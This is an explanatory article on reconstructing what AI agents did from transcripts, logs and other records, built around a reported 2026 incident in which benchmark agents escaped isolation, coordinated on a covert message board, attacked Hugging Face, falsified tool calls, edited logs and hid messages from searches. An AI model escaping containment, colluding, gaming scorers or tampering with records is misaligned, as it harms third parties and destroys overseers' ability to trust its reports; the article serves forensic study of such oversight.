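# Inferring what an AI system did from logs and other indirect records

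## What the records are and what they can show

In AI research, log analysis means working out what an AI system did from logs, the records of its activity. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for the text that goes into and comes out of a model, the results of any tools, and metadata such as timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Most of the work concerns agents, language models that act in a loop, calling software tools until they finish or something stops them. A run can take thousands of steps, usually with nobody watching, so evaluators, auditors and sometimes the victims of an attack read the logs afterwards.

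A score is a poor substitute for examining the records. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or may have copied the patch from the project's version history, and that it gets the same score either way.

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to repair a function that reads dates and tells it to leave the tests alone. Twenty minutes later, the agent reports in its final message that all 14 tests pass. The transcript, which is the ordered log of one run, contains a command that starts the tests and, below it, the output "14 passed". But when the developer compares the project folder with a copy from before the run, they find that one test file has changed. The expected date in one of its tests was 1 March and is now 2 March.

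Each of these records shows only a little. The final message shows that the model produced a sentence about 14 tests. The transcript shows that the harness, the software that hosts and records the run, logged a tool call (a request from the model for some software action) and the text that came back. The folder comparison shows that the file differs from the earlier copy. These records don't show that the agent made the change, since a setup script could have done it, or that the change came before the test command. They also don't show that the code would fail the original test, or that the agent meant to cheat, since it may have thought the old date was a mistake.

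### The parts of a run

Kirgis and colleagues divide the records of a run into everything the agent starts with, its step-by-step activity, and everything it produces. They also sort the records by the component that writes them. The benchmark supplies the tasks and their solutions, and the model supplies text. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and feedback loops that turns a model into an agent. The harness connects these components. It also hosts the agent's workspace, usually a container (an isolated environment), tracks the model's calls, and handles the grading.

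The agent's inputs come from several sources. The benchmark supplies the task instructions and constraints, the scaffold supplies the list of tools and the stopping conditions, and there may also be a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task). Reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can therefore take some effort, but it is needed to judge what the agent did. In the invented run, editing the test breached instructions only if the model had been told to leave the tests alone.

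The agent then works in a loop. At each step the model writes text, often starting with a chain of thought, which is the reasoning that precedes an action. The text may revise a plan, request a tool call or give an answer. Whatever the tool returns, including error messages, becomes input to the next step. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

A transcript mixes text that the model wrote with text that other software returned, and a reader has to distinguish the two. When "14 passed" appears in a tool result, it normally comes from the test program, but the model can write the same words in its final message whether or not any test ran.

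The outputs are the final submission and its grading. A grader may compare the answer with a stored solution, run tests, or ask another language model to judge. Because graders make mistakes too, Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader received, the rubric it applied and its decision. How much of the log an investigator needs depends on the question. The loop alone may be enough to show that an agent can do something difficult. To decide whether the agent engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, the investigator also needs the full instructions.

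### Traces outside the transcript

A transcript covers what passed through the harness. A program that an agent starts can do things the harness never handles, and these leave traces in network logs, in changed files and settings, and in the logs of third parties whose computers the program reached. Billing records can help a little by showing that an account used a certain number of tokens at a certain hour, though not what it used them for.

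A security incident in July 2026 left records of most of these kinds. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they turned an internal package repository into a message board, reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, with their chains of thought, and a copy of the message board that held over 70,000 messages and files. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning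 and collaboration* (2026), estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. There was also so much text that the researchers had to give much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

Some of the outside traces predate the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic probing of machines for open connections, on 27 June. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package repository had gone down, they found an unauthorised user account, plugins that could run commands, and configuration changes. They inferred from these that agents had gained administrator-level control of the repository.

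Hugging Face had to investigate as the target of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an action log of more than 17,000 events, from which the company reconstructed a timeline and listed the credentials the intruder had touched. It still did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether that model ran on a commercial service or could be downloaded by anyone. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, after its own investigation had found Hugging Face credentials. A later forensic summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), explains where the action log came from. The agents had used a third party's computing sandbox as a staging post, and Hugging Face retrieved logs from it and matched them against its own platform's logs.

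### Direct and indirect evidence

Courts have terms for the gap between a record and the fact it supports. The Ninth Circuit's *1.12 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, defines direct evidence as direct proof of a fact, such as a witness's testimony about what that witness saw. It defines circumstantial evidence as proof of other facts from which a jury could find the fact in question. Wet pavement in the morning is circumstantial evidence of rain in the night, but a garden hose left running could also explain it. The court's criminal instruction, *1.5 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, also calls circumstantial evidence "indirect".

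Whether a log entry is direct or indirect evidence depends on the claim. The line "14 passed" is direct evidence that the harness logged those words. It is indirect evidence that 14 tests ran and passed, because the reader must assume that the test program worked, that its output reached the log intact, and that nobody has altered the log since. The changed test file is direct evidence that two copies differ and indirect evidence about who caused the difference. If the developer restores the original tests and runs them against the agent's code, the result is direct evidence of whether that code passes, but not of what the agent intended.

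The Ninth Circuit's instruction gives direct and indirect evidence equal standing in law and lets the jury decide how much weight to give each. The same approach suits logs, which often provide only indirect evidence. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on whether some other explanation would have left the same traces.

### Four kinds of claim

Investigators use these records to try to answer four questions: whether an act occurred, how often such acts occur, what caused them, and what the system knew or intended. Answering one does not answer the others, although incident write-ups easily confuse them.

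One sound instance is enough to show that something occurred. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare, and a person can check each candidate by hand, so the search should prioritize finding every instance over avoiding false alarms.

Measuring how often a behaviour occurs is harder than showing that it occurred once. One transcript is enough to show that an agent edited a test, but the claim that a model edits tests in 3% of runs requires records of all the runs, including those without an edit, and a fixed definition of an edit. Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is impractical, so the count usually comes from a scanner, which is a keyword rule, program or language model that searches logs for a specified behaviour. A scanner's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, its recall is the share of true cases that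 it flags, and its specificity is the share of cases without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. Prevalence, the number people actually want, is the true share of runs in which the behaviour occurs.

The definition alone can change that number a lot. When METR used a language model to look for agents with a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, it found at least 20%. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also included other ways of tampering with the scorer. Even a simple count of agents can change as more complete records become available. Hugging Face's forensic summary refers to "the agent" in the singular, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presented METR's count of 700 as a correction to the earlier belief that there were one or two.

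Claims about cause need a comparison. In the invented run, the edited test may have made no difference, if the repaired code would have passed the original test anyway. Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts to start by tabulating how often a behaviour appears in successful and in failed runs, and to avoid causal claims unless they have an experiment or something close to one. In METR's account, the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. METR concluded that impossible tasks drive agents to look for cheats, which is very plausible. Measuring the effect would require running the same model on solvable tasks, but METR could not query the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

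Hugging Face and METR reached different conclusions about the motive for the same attack. Hugging Face had shell commands and platform logs, and believed that the intruder wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR had the chains of thought, and found that the main aim seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked so as to fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. Either motive could explain this, so the list of opened files could not have settled the question. METR's reading seems better supported, although reasoning text is itself an unreliable guide to why a model acts.

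### Where an inference can fail

Any of these claims depends on the system having recorded the event correctly, on nobody, including the agent, having altered the record later, and on the investigator finding the entry and reading it correctly. A finding that an act occurred can hold despite gaps elsewhere in the logs, but gaps make a finding that it never occurred much less reliable, because the act may be among the missing events.

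The Hugging Face investigation encountered unrecorded events early on. Containers in OpenAI's evaluation sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped its recent activity from the transcript but did not affect the message board. In its chain of thought, one agent reasoned about its own messages, which it could not remember sending.

Grading records are often wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline portion of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent plays a customer-service representative, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Eight of these were errors in the simulated database or the grading, and the rest were inconsistent policies or ambiguous instructions. When they excluded all 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An investigator who trusted the logged scores would have tried to explain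 a weakness in the agents that was partly due to faulty tasks.

People with access to the files used to be the main worry about alteration, but METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified tool calls. METR's first search for deception missed all of these calls. It found them only in follow-up work, and then built a separate search for transcript tampering. Searches of ordinary computers can also miss relevant evidence. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a review by the US standards institute NIST, notes that there are often several ways to search for information, and that two examiners may find different subsets of what is relevant.

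Misreading is perhaps the hardest to notice, because the entry is there and seems to make sense. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, warns in its summary of the NIST review that the meaning of a digital trace can change between versions of an operating system or application. Misreading is also more likely when agents invent their own shorthand. The word "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly on the message board, and the METR researchers took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

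## Choosing the question and getting access to the records

How much evidence an investigator needs depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues call this the burden of proof and advise analysts to settle it first. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that coding agents sometimes delete databases, and the main danger is missing such cases. An investigator who wants to know how often agents delete databases, or whether a new prompt makes them do it more, also has to worry about false alarms.

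Suppose agents edited tests in 100 of 10,000 runs. A scanner catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, or 198 runs, for a total of 288 flagged runs. This is a good result if the question is whether any agent edited a test, because a person can read 288 transcripts and confirm the 90 cases. But an analyst who reports the share of flagged runs as the rate of test editing gets 2.9%, when the true rate is 1%. Reading the flagged runs corrects the estimate to 0.9%, which is close only because the scanner missed few cases. If it had missed half of them, the corrected estimate would have been 0.5%, and reading the flagged runs would not have revealed the missed cases.

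Errors do more damage to a comparison when they are more common in one group than in the other. For example, agents that edit tests skilfully may tend both to pass and to escape the scanner. The edits the scanner finds would then come mostly from failed runs, and the analyst may conclude that editing tests doesn't help an agent pass. For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues warn that a causal analysis can give a biased answer unless the analyst attends to both kinds of error.

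### Defining the act

An analyst can't tell from a log whether an agent cheated without first deciding what counts as cheating. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a procedure they call the funnel. The analyst starts with a general question, reads some transcripts to learn what could be mistaken for the behaviour, and narrows the question until it becomes a set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

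One analysis of the simulated airline agents in τ-Bench examined whether customers could talk an agent into breaking company policy. Its final rubric counts a case only if a clear policy forbade what the customer wanted, the customer pressed for it anyway, and the agent then did it, or promised to, to satisfy the customer. Wrongly cancelling a booking without any pressure is a different error and does not count. The analyst can check the first condition in the policy text, the second in the customer's messages, and the third in the tool calls that change a booking. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give way, although the two models had about the same score on the benchmark itself.

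For the invented run in which a test's expected date changed from 1 March to 2 March, a workable definition of cheating might have four conditions:

- The developer had told the model to leave the tests alone.
- Nobody withdrew that instruction during the run.
- The agent, and not some other program, changed the file.
- The agent's code passes the edited test but fails the original one.

The investigator can check the first two in the instructions and messages the model received, and the third in the tool calls and the file's history. Checking the last requires running the original test. The list does not include intent, but many readers will assume it when they see the word "cheat", so an investigator who has not tried to prove intent should say so or choose another word.

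It also helps to write down the rival explanations at this stage, with what would count against each. An investigator who waits until they have read everything can easily fit almost any log to the explanation that already seemed likely. If a setup script changed the date, a copy of the folder from just before the agent's first step will already contain 2 March. If the agent was correcting a real mistake in the test, the project's documentation should support 2 March. If a formatting tool rewrote the file, it probably rewrote others too.

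The funnel requires the analyst to read transcripts before the definition is final, so the usual practice is to develop the rubric on one batch of transcripts and test it on another. Kirgis and colleagues recommend holding out a set in this way and having people check the labels. Even then, careful readers disagree. When they compared their own manual check of the 50 airline tasks with one by a team at Amazon AGI, the two teams agreed on 41 tasks. At least one team considered 29 of the tasks faulty, but both teams agreed that a task was faulty in only 20 cases.

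### Records that must exist

Every condition in a definition needs a record that could show whether it holds. Missing context is the most common obstacle, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Besides the full instructions, an analyst may need the result of each task to tell whether a behaviour is correlated with success. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had agreed to establish the sequence of key actions, but the transcripts they received gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions.

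Legal duties to keep logs are much less specific than this. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets them for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Once those rules apply, Article 12 will require these systems to be able to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 will require the companies that supply and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 73 obliges suppliers to report serious incidents. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 describes the purposes of logging but doesn't list the events to log. It doesn't mention tool calls, reasoning text or messages between agents, so a company has to decide how much of an agent's run to keep.

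In the United States, the attack on Hugging Face has drawn attention to bills that would give outsiders a formal role in oversight. *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links the incident with progress on SB 813, a Californian bill about independent verification organisations. In Congress, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, wants to require companies to report containment failures. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, one of two proposals for a framework of independent oversight described in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In the Hugging Face case, the outside researchers got access by agreement with OpenAI.

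### Levels of access

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed a standard for investigating such incidents. It had already documented 44 cases, across several companies, of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wanted investigators to trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes.

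This would take weeks or months and require far more than a set of transcripts. METR asked that investigators be able to run every model involved, interview staff, and use language models to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggested ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. The table compares these kinds of access with what METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI.

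| Access | What it can help establish | In the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts selected for signs of the incident | That particular acts occurred | Yes, on the first two visits |
| All transcripts that meet a stated rule | Rates and sequences within that group | Yes, on the third visit, for agents whose transcripts mentioned the message board's address |
| Staff interviews | How the company made the records, and facts that are not in them | Yes, nine researchers in some depth |
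| Running the models | Whether the behaviour recurs, and under what conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents |
| Training data and ablation tests | How the behaviour arose | No, the question was out of scope |

How transcripts are selected affects how readers can use the numbers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and the final set of about 1,300 transcripts was built around agents that had found the message board. METR's estimate that about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack therefore describes agents that used the board. Using it to estimate how likely an agent given an ExploitGym task is to attack another company would produce a figure that is far too high.

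Interviews can supply facts that transcripts don't contain. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases. An agent with that training might follow a request on the message board because it took the request for a legitimate instruction, not because it was generally willing to break rules. The investigators could not pursue this explanation because causes in training were outside their scope.

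### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July that limited them to seven questions. OpenAI set the period to run from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to its package repository, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Hugging Face also reports cutting off the agents on 13 July, which gives the end date some outside support. The period excluded earlier incidents during training, where agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and a further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also left out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done anything worse, and how good OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were.

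Six of the seven questions closely matched ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question is reasonable, but it is also the one whose answer could shift some of the blame away from the model. Testing the answer properly would have required the deactivated internal model, which OpenAI's own researchers could not use either.

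The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. The public report opens by stating that OpenAI made no redactions important to the report's conclusions except where the text notes them. The company also commented on drafts, and the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

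METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free and estimates that this use was worth about $400,000. It also depended on OpenAI in smaller ways. OpenAI's filters against hacking requests interfered with the analysis until the company provided a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Press coverage was critical of these terms. The Indian Express pointed out that OpenAI dictated them, limited the scope to a single week and let the researchers in for only a few days. The formal period was longer than a week, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so the criticism is fair in substance. Other critics went further and said that nobody should call the work independent. They argued that researchers who need the company's goodwill to get access to the next incident cannot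 report freely on this one, especially when the company can redact what they publish.

The investigators concede part of this in a footnote. They write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims on the seven questions. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and twice inviting them back to see more data, and they regard the exercise as a strong precedent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the work a third-party assessment and says that it informed the company's own analysis.

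The critics seem right to dispute the word "independent". An investigation whose subject chooses the dates, agrees to the questions and can redact the report is not independent in the way that an air-accident inquiry is. But its findings are not all equally doubtful. OpenAI had little to gain from a report that 700 of its agents attacked another company, or that some of them falsified their own tool calls, so its influence over the text is a poor reason to disbelieve those findings. The terms are a much stronger reason to doubt any reassurance that a reader might draw from the report. The omission of May and the week after 13 July is no evidence that those periods were uneventful, and OpenAI itself has said that they were not. The changes of emphasis and tone are harder to assess because a reader would need the earlier drafts.

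### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work within the company. Anthropic promises them access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training, which the Hugging Face investigators never had. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first such evaluator and will fund the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture apparently doesn't meet. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and says it is discussing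 pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. METR is investigating incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI had tried a version of this before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI's devices, which stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent. On these terms, an outsider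 can learn much more about a company's systems than the Hugging Face investigators did, but can publish much less of it.

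## Estimating how much of the record is missing

A gap in a log often looks like a quiet period. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish audit logs, the records that let customers see who created an API key or removed a user. That smaller service then dropped 18 types of event from the logs. OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events, and a separate fault had disrupted its other monitoring. It learned of the problem from a customer in February 2026, according to its public notice (OpenAI, 2026). It could rebuild only some of the lost entries, and the data it used did not record who had made each change. For six types of event, it could recover only the latest update, so a key changed five times may appear to have changed once.

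A customer could have found this gap by listing the API keys created since November, picking 20 at random, and searching the audit log for the creation of each one. The same check works wherever two sources record the same events separately. The investigator draws a random sample of events from the first source and searches for each one in the second. The share found is an estimate of the second source's completeness, meaning how much of the relevant activity it contains. The sample has to come from the source that is not in question, because events drawn from the audit log would all be in the audit log.

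### Tracing messages in the Hugging Face investigation

The researchers from METR and Redwood had two such sources, the agents' transcripts and the message board. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts and then about 200 more, roughly 285 in total. OpenAI had assembled these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's domain name and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. Only the board could show how many other agents had taken part, because every message on it must have had a writer.

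The board held about 1.2 million entries, but some 87% of them were fragments of fewer than 6,000 files. A random sample of entries would have been mostly fragments, and could have counted a single large file thousands of times. METR therefore sampled 100 of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files, and had a language model search the transcripts for the agents that wrote and read each one. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the writers of only three of those.

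When OpenAI searched the same transcripts more closely, it found the writers of six of the 15 messages. In a larger check, it drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those.

These results led the investigation to a fuller set of transcripts. METR had asked for a broader set on 3 August, but OpenAI had preferred to continue with the existing ones because collecting more would take substantial time. On 12 August, OpenAI sent the results of its own tracing and invited the researchers back to examine more transcripts. A single text search for the board's address had produced 1,196 new ones, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers drew another 100 messages and told the model to keep trying new methods when a search failed. The model found the exact tool call behind each of 93 messages, and for six more it found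 the agent but not the action.

| Transcripts searched | Messages sampled | Traced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | Attack-related, METR's search | 3 of 15 to a writer | 4% to 48% |
| About 285 | The same messages, OpenAI's closer search | 6 of 15 to a writer | 16% to 68% |
| About 285 | Clearly attack-related, OpenAI's larger sample | 25% of about 300 to a writer | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | All non-file messages | 93 of 100 to an exact action | 86% to 97% |
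| About 1,300 | All non-file messages | 99 of 100 to an agent | 95% to 100% |

The intervals in the last column account for random variation in which messages were sampled. If the true share of traceable messages is *p*, the number traced in a random sample of *n* follows a binomial distribution. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of tracing the observed number or fewer is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the value at which the chance of tracing that number or more is 2.5%. If three of 15 messages are traced, the interval runs from about 4% to 48%.

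Fifteen messages were therefore too few to show whether the transcripts contained most of the attack activity. They might have, since the interval still reached 68% after OpenAI's closer search. OpenAI's larger sample made that very unlikely. Samples also need to be large when nothing seems to be missing. If an investigator finds every one of *n* sampled events, the missing share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% for a sample of 100. To rule out a gap of more than 1%, the investigator would have to sample about 300 events and find them all.

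None of these intervals accounts for search errors. The increase from three to six did not come from sampling, because both searches used the same messages and transcripts. A search can fail because the record is missing or because the searcher overlooked it. If a source contains a share *c* of the events and the search finds a share *r* of those, the investigator will find only *c* × *r* of all events. If *c* were 40% and *r* were 50%, the result would be 20%, which is what the first search produced. OpenAI's 25% is also a little low for this reason, and the company put the share of attack activity in the 285 transcripts at roughly 30%.

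False matches bias the estimate in the other direction. Telling a language model to keep searching until it finds a writer reduces the number of overlooked messages, but it may also lead the model to accept a doubtful match. One way to measure this would be to add a few invented messages to the sample and count how many the model claims to have found a writer for.

The rows in METR's breakdown of the final sample add up to 101 messages, not 100. The most likely explanation is that one message, which a background script wrote, appears in two rows, once because the agent's transcript had ended by then and once because the search found the script but not the moment it wrote the message. Counting it once leaves six messages with a known agent but no known action, which matches the report's text and barely changes the estimate.

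### Agents covered and activity covered

The 93 and the 99 measure different things. METR concludes that the agents in its final set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that their transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it, because a transcript doesn't always cover everything its agent did. Three of the sampled messages appeared between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours after the writer's transcript ended. Two others came from a period that a container reset had erased.

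The figure of "well over 95%" is a reasonable best guess, but the sample doesn't establish it. The lower limit of the interval for 99 of 100 is slightly below 95%, and the breakdown lists several of the matches as only likely because they rest on clues such as an agent's name and the content of the message. Agents usually kept to one name, but at least one accidentally posted under another agent's name. Counting only the definite matches gives 95 of 100, with an interval of about 89% to 98%.

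Neither figure gives the share of agents whose transcripts the researchers had. An agent that posts 500 messages is 500 times as likely to turn up in the sample as an agent that posts one. Suppose 1,000 agents posted 60 messages each and 200 posted one each. Transcripts that left out those 200 agents would be missing a sixth of the agents but only 0.3% of the messages, and a sample of 100 messages would probably include none of theirs. Agents that read the board without posting can't appear in the sample. To estimate how many agents are missing, an investigator would need to sample from a list of agents, such as the evaluation's launch records.

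Where a search starts also affects what it can reveal. METR built a second database by extracting messages from the transcripts and matching those that agents wrote with those that others read. This was easier to do at scale and gave much more context, but it couldn't reveal missing transcripts, since every entry came from a transcript the researchers already had. The database contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, compared with just over 70,000 messages and files on the board. METR thinks the surplus came partly from duplicates and mostly from messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. If so, the gap doesn't show that the board had lost a third of its contents.

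### Records that are missing for a reason

Gaps do less harm when they fall at random. If a random tenth of an agent's actions go unrecorded, the rest still give a fair estimate of how often it did something. If the gaps are related to the behaviour under study, the error can be large. Suppose 10% of all actions are missing from the record and 2% of the recorded actions are attempts to break out of a container. The true rate of attempts is 1.8% if none of the missing actions were attempts and 11.8% if all of them were.

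Selecting transcripts by keyword creates such gaps. A set chosen for signs of an intrusion will contain mostly intruders, whatever their share of all the agents, and may still miss most of them. OpenAI's search terms included Hugging Face's domain name, yet the resulting 285 transcripts held only about 30% of the attack activity. METR could not tell from that set how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The fuller set let METR trace messages to their writers and readers and reconstruct the agents' joint projects.

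Keyword searches can also distort comparisons between models. Dubois and colleagues looked for agents that had refused cybersecurity tasks by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but reading the transcripts revealed clear refusals that used none of these words, and the wording varied between generations of models. An analyst who kept only the matching transcripts might conclude that one generation refused less often when it had only phrased its refusals differently.

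Removing incomplete runs is also a form of selection, though it looks more innocent. Dubois and colleagues removed them when preparing their own database, which left 1,247 transcripts, and checked that each combination of model and evaluation had the same number of samples. That makes sense for comparing models on equal terms, but they say the decision should depend on the purpose of the analysis, and they recommend reading some runs that hit limits or ran into errors.

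Incomplete runs may matter most in an incident investigation. On the Hugging Face message board, an agent called 62370 urged another, 53927, to try to force a container reset, although the attempt might permanently crash its container. Agent 53927 announced the experiment and never reported back. METR found that 53927's transcript ends right after the attempt. A filter that kept only complete runs could have removed this transcript, the agent's own record of what it tried. It is safer to keep such runs, mark them as incomplete, and report how many there are.

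Truncation also affected the end of the attack. A large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them. The 11 agents that GPT-5.6 Sol rated as the most important coordinators of the attack were all gone by early that morning. Some transcripts from this group are missing their final part, and METR thinks these missing endings and the sudden stop explain why its searches found fewer final submissions than it expected. The transcripts are therefore a poor guide to which cheating methods the agents would have used in the end.

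The container resets that wiped agents' recent activity came in waves, and two of the larger ones fell late on 10 July and early on 11 July, just as the attack was starting. METR estimates from the timing of the resets that they erased 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Its first calculation gave 7.5%, which it considers too high for reasons that OpenAI redacted. The message sample, in which two of 100 messages were lost, is consistent with the lower estimate but is a weak check on it, because the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

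METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that some of the resets followed agents' experiments with breaking out of their containers and falsifying tool calls. If so, this behaviour would be more common in the erased minutes than in the surviving ones, and a rate calculated from the surviving transcripts would be too low. Tracing messages can't show whether agents altered any records deliberately.

### Activity outside both sources

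Tracing can't detect activity that left no trace in either source. The final estimate of more than 90% applies to activity on one message board, and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned that board. Investigators can infer very little from the estimate about agents that never used the board. They can also infer little about what the board's users did elsewhere, because a message on the board can lead them only to the agent that posted it.

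The agents also communicated outside the main board. They had an earlier board, which passed messages by requesting web pages with invented names, and they shared files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the package repository. METR considers this plausible but did not check it carefully. When the researchers searched for other channels, they missed messages that agents had hidden in the "property" fields of stored files. They found these only by accident, in a separate search for deleted messages. Both searches may have missed other channels.

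Hugging Face's reconstruction has a similar limit. The forensic summary that Schneier on Security reproduces counts about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover" from the logs of the agents' staging post, so the figure is a minimum. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that retrieved data from Hugging Face through a public screenshot service, and the staging post's logs may not show every such request. Hugging Face could estimate the shortfall by sampling requests in its own platform logs that used the stolen credentials and checking how many appear in the recovered logs.

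The researchers had almost nothing to compare for the earliest part of the investigation period. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the package repository with a fresh copy, which it says erased the messages on the board that agents were using at the time. METR saw no board activity from 26 June to 6 July and only one transcript from before the replacement. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents spent much of that time running commands on the repository with administrator-level access and sharing credentials. The report also says that OpenAI preserved the old repository's storage, so the messages may still exist. OpenAI assured the researchers that no critical steps towards the attack were missing from those ten days, but they had no second source to check this against.

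## Checking whether the record was altered

In the invented run, the transcript contains the line "14 passed". If the harness saved that transcript in the project folder, the agent could have edited it with the same tools it used on the code. If the harness saved it on a separate server, the agent would have had to break in first, although the company that runs the server could still change the file. Before reading a log closely, an investigator should therefore find out who could write to it and which of them had a reason to alter it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) defines a claim as auditable only if whoever makes it names the records that would settle it and who writes each one.

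### Who can write to the log

Logs in the agent's own workspace are the easiest to alter. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agents with operating systems, where the kernel, the core program that controls the machine, writes the audit trail. The agents in the comparison wrote their own transcripts, in files that their tools could modify. In the Hugging Face incident, agents often edited or deleted the logs they found in their containers. This did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a different mechanism recorded them. The agents usually realised that the files they could reach were probably not the ones that mattered, but some changed them anyway in case it helped.

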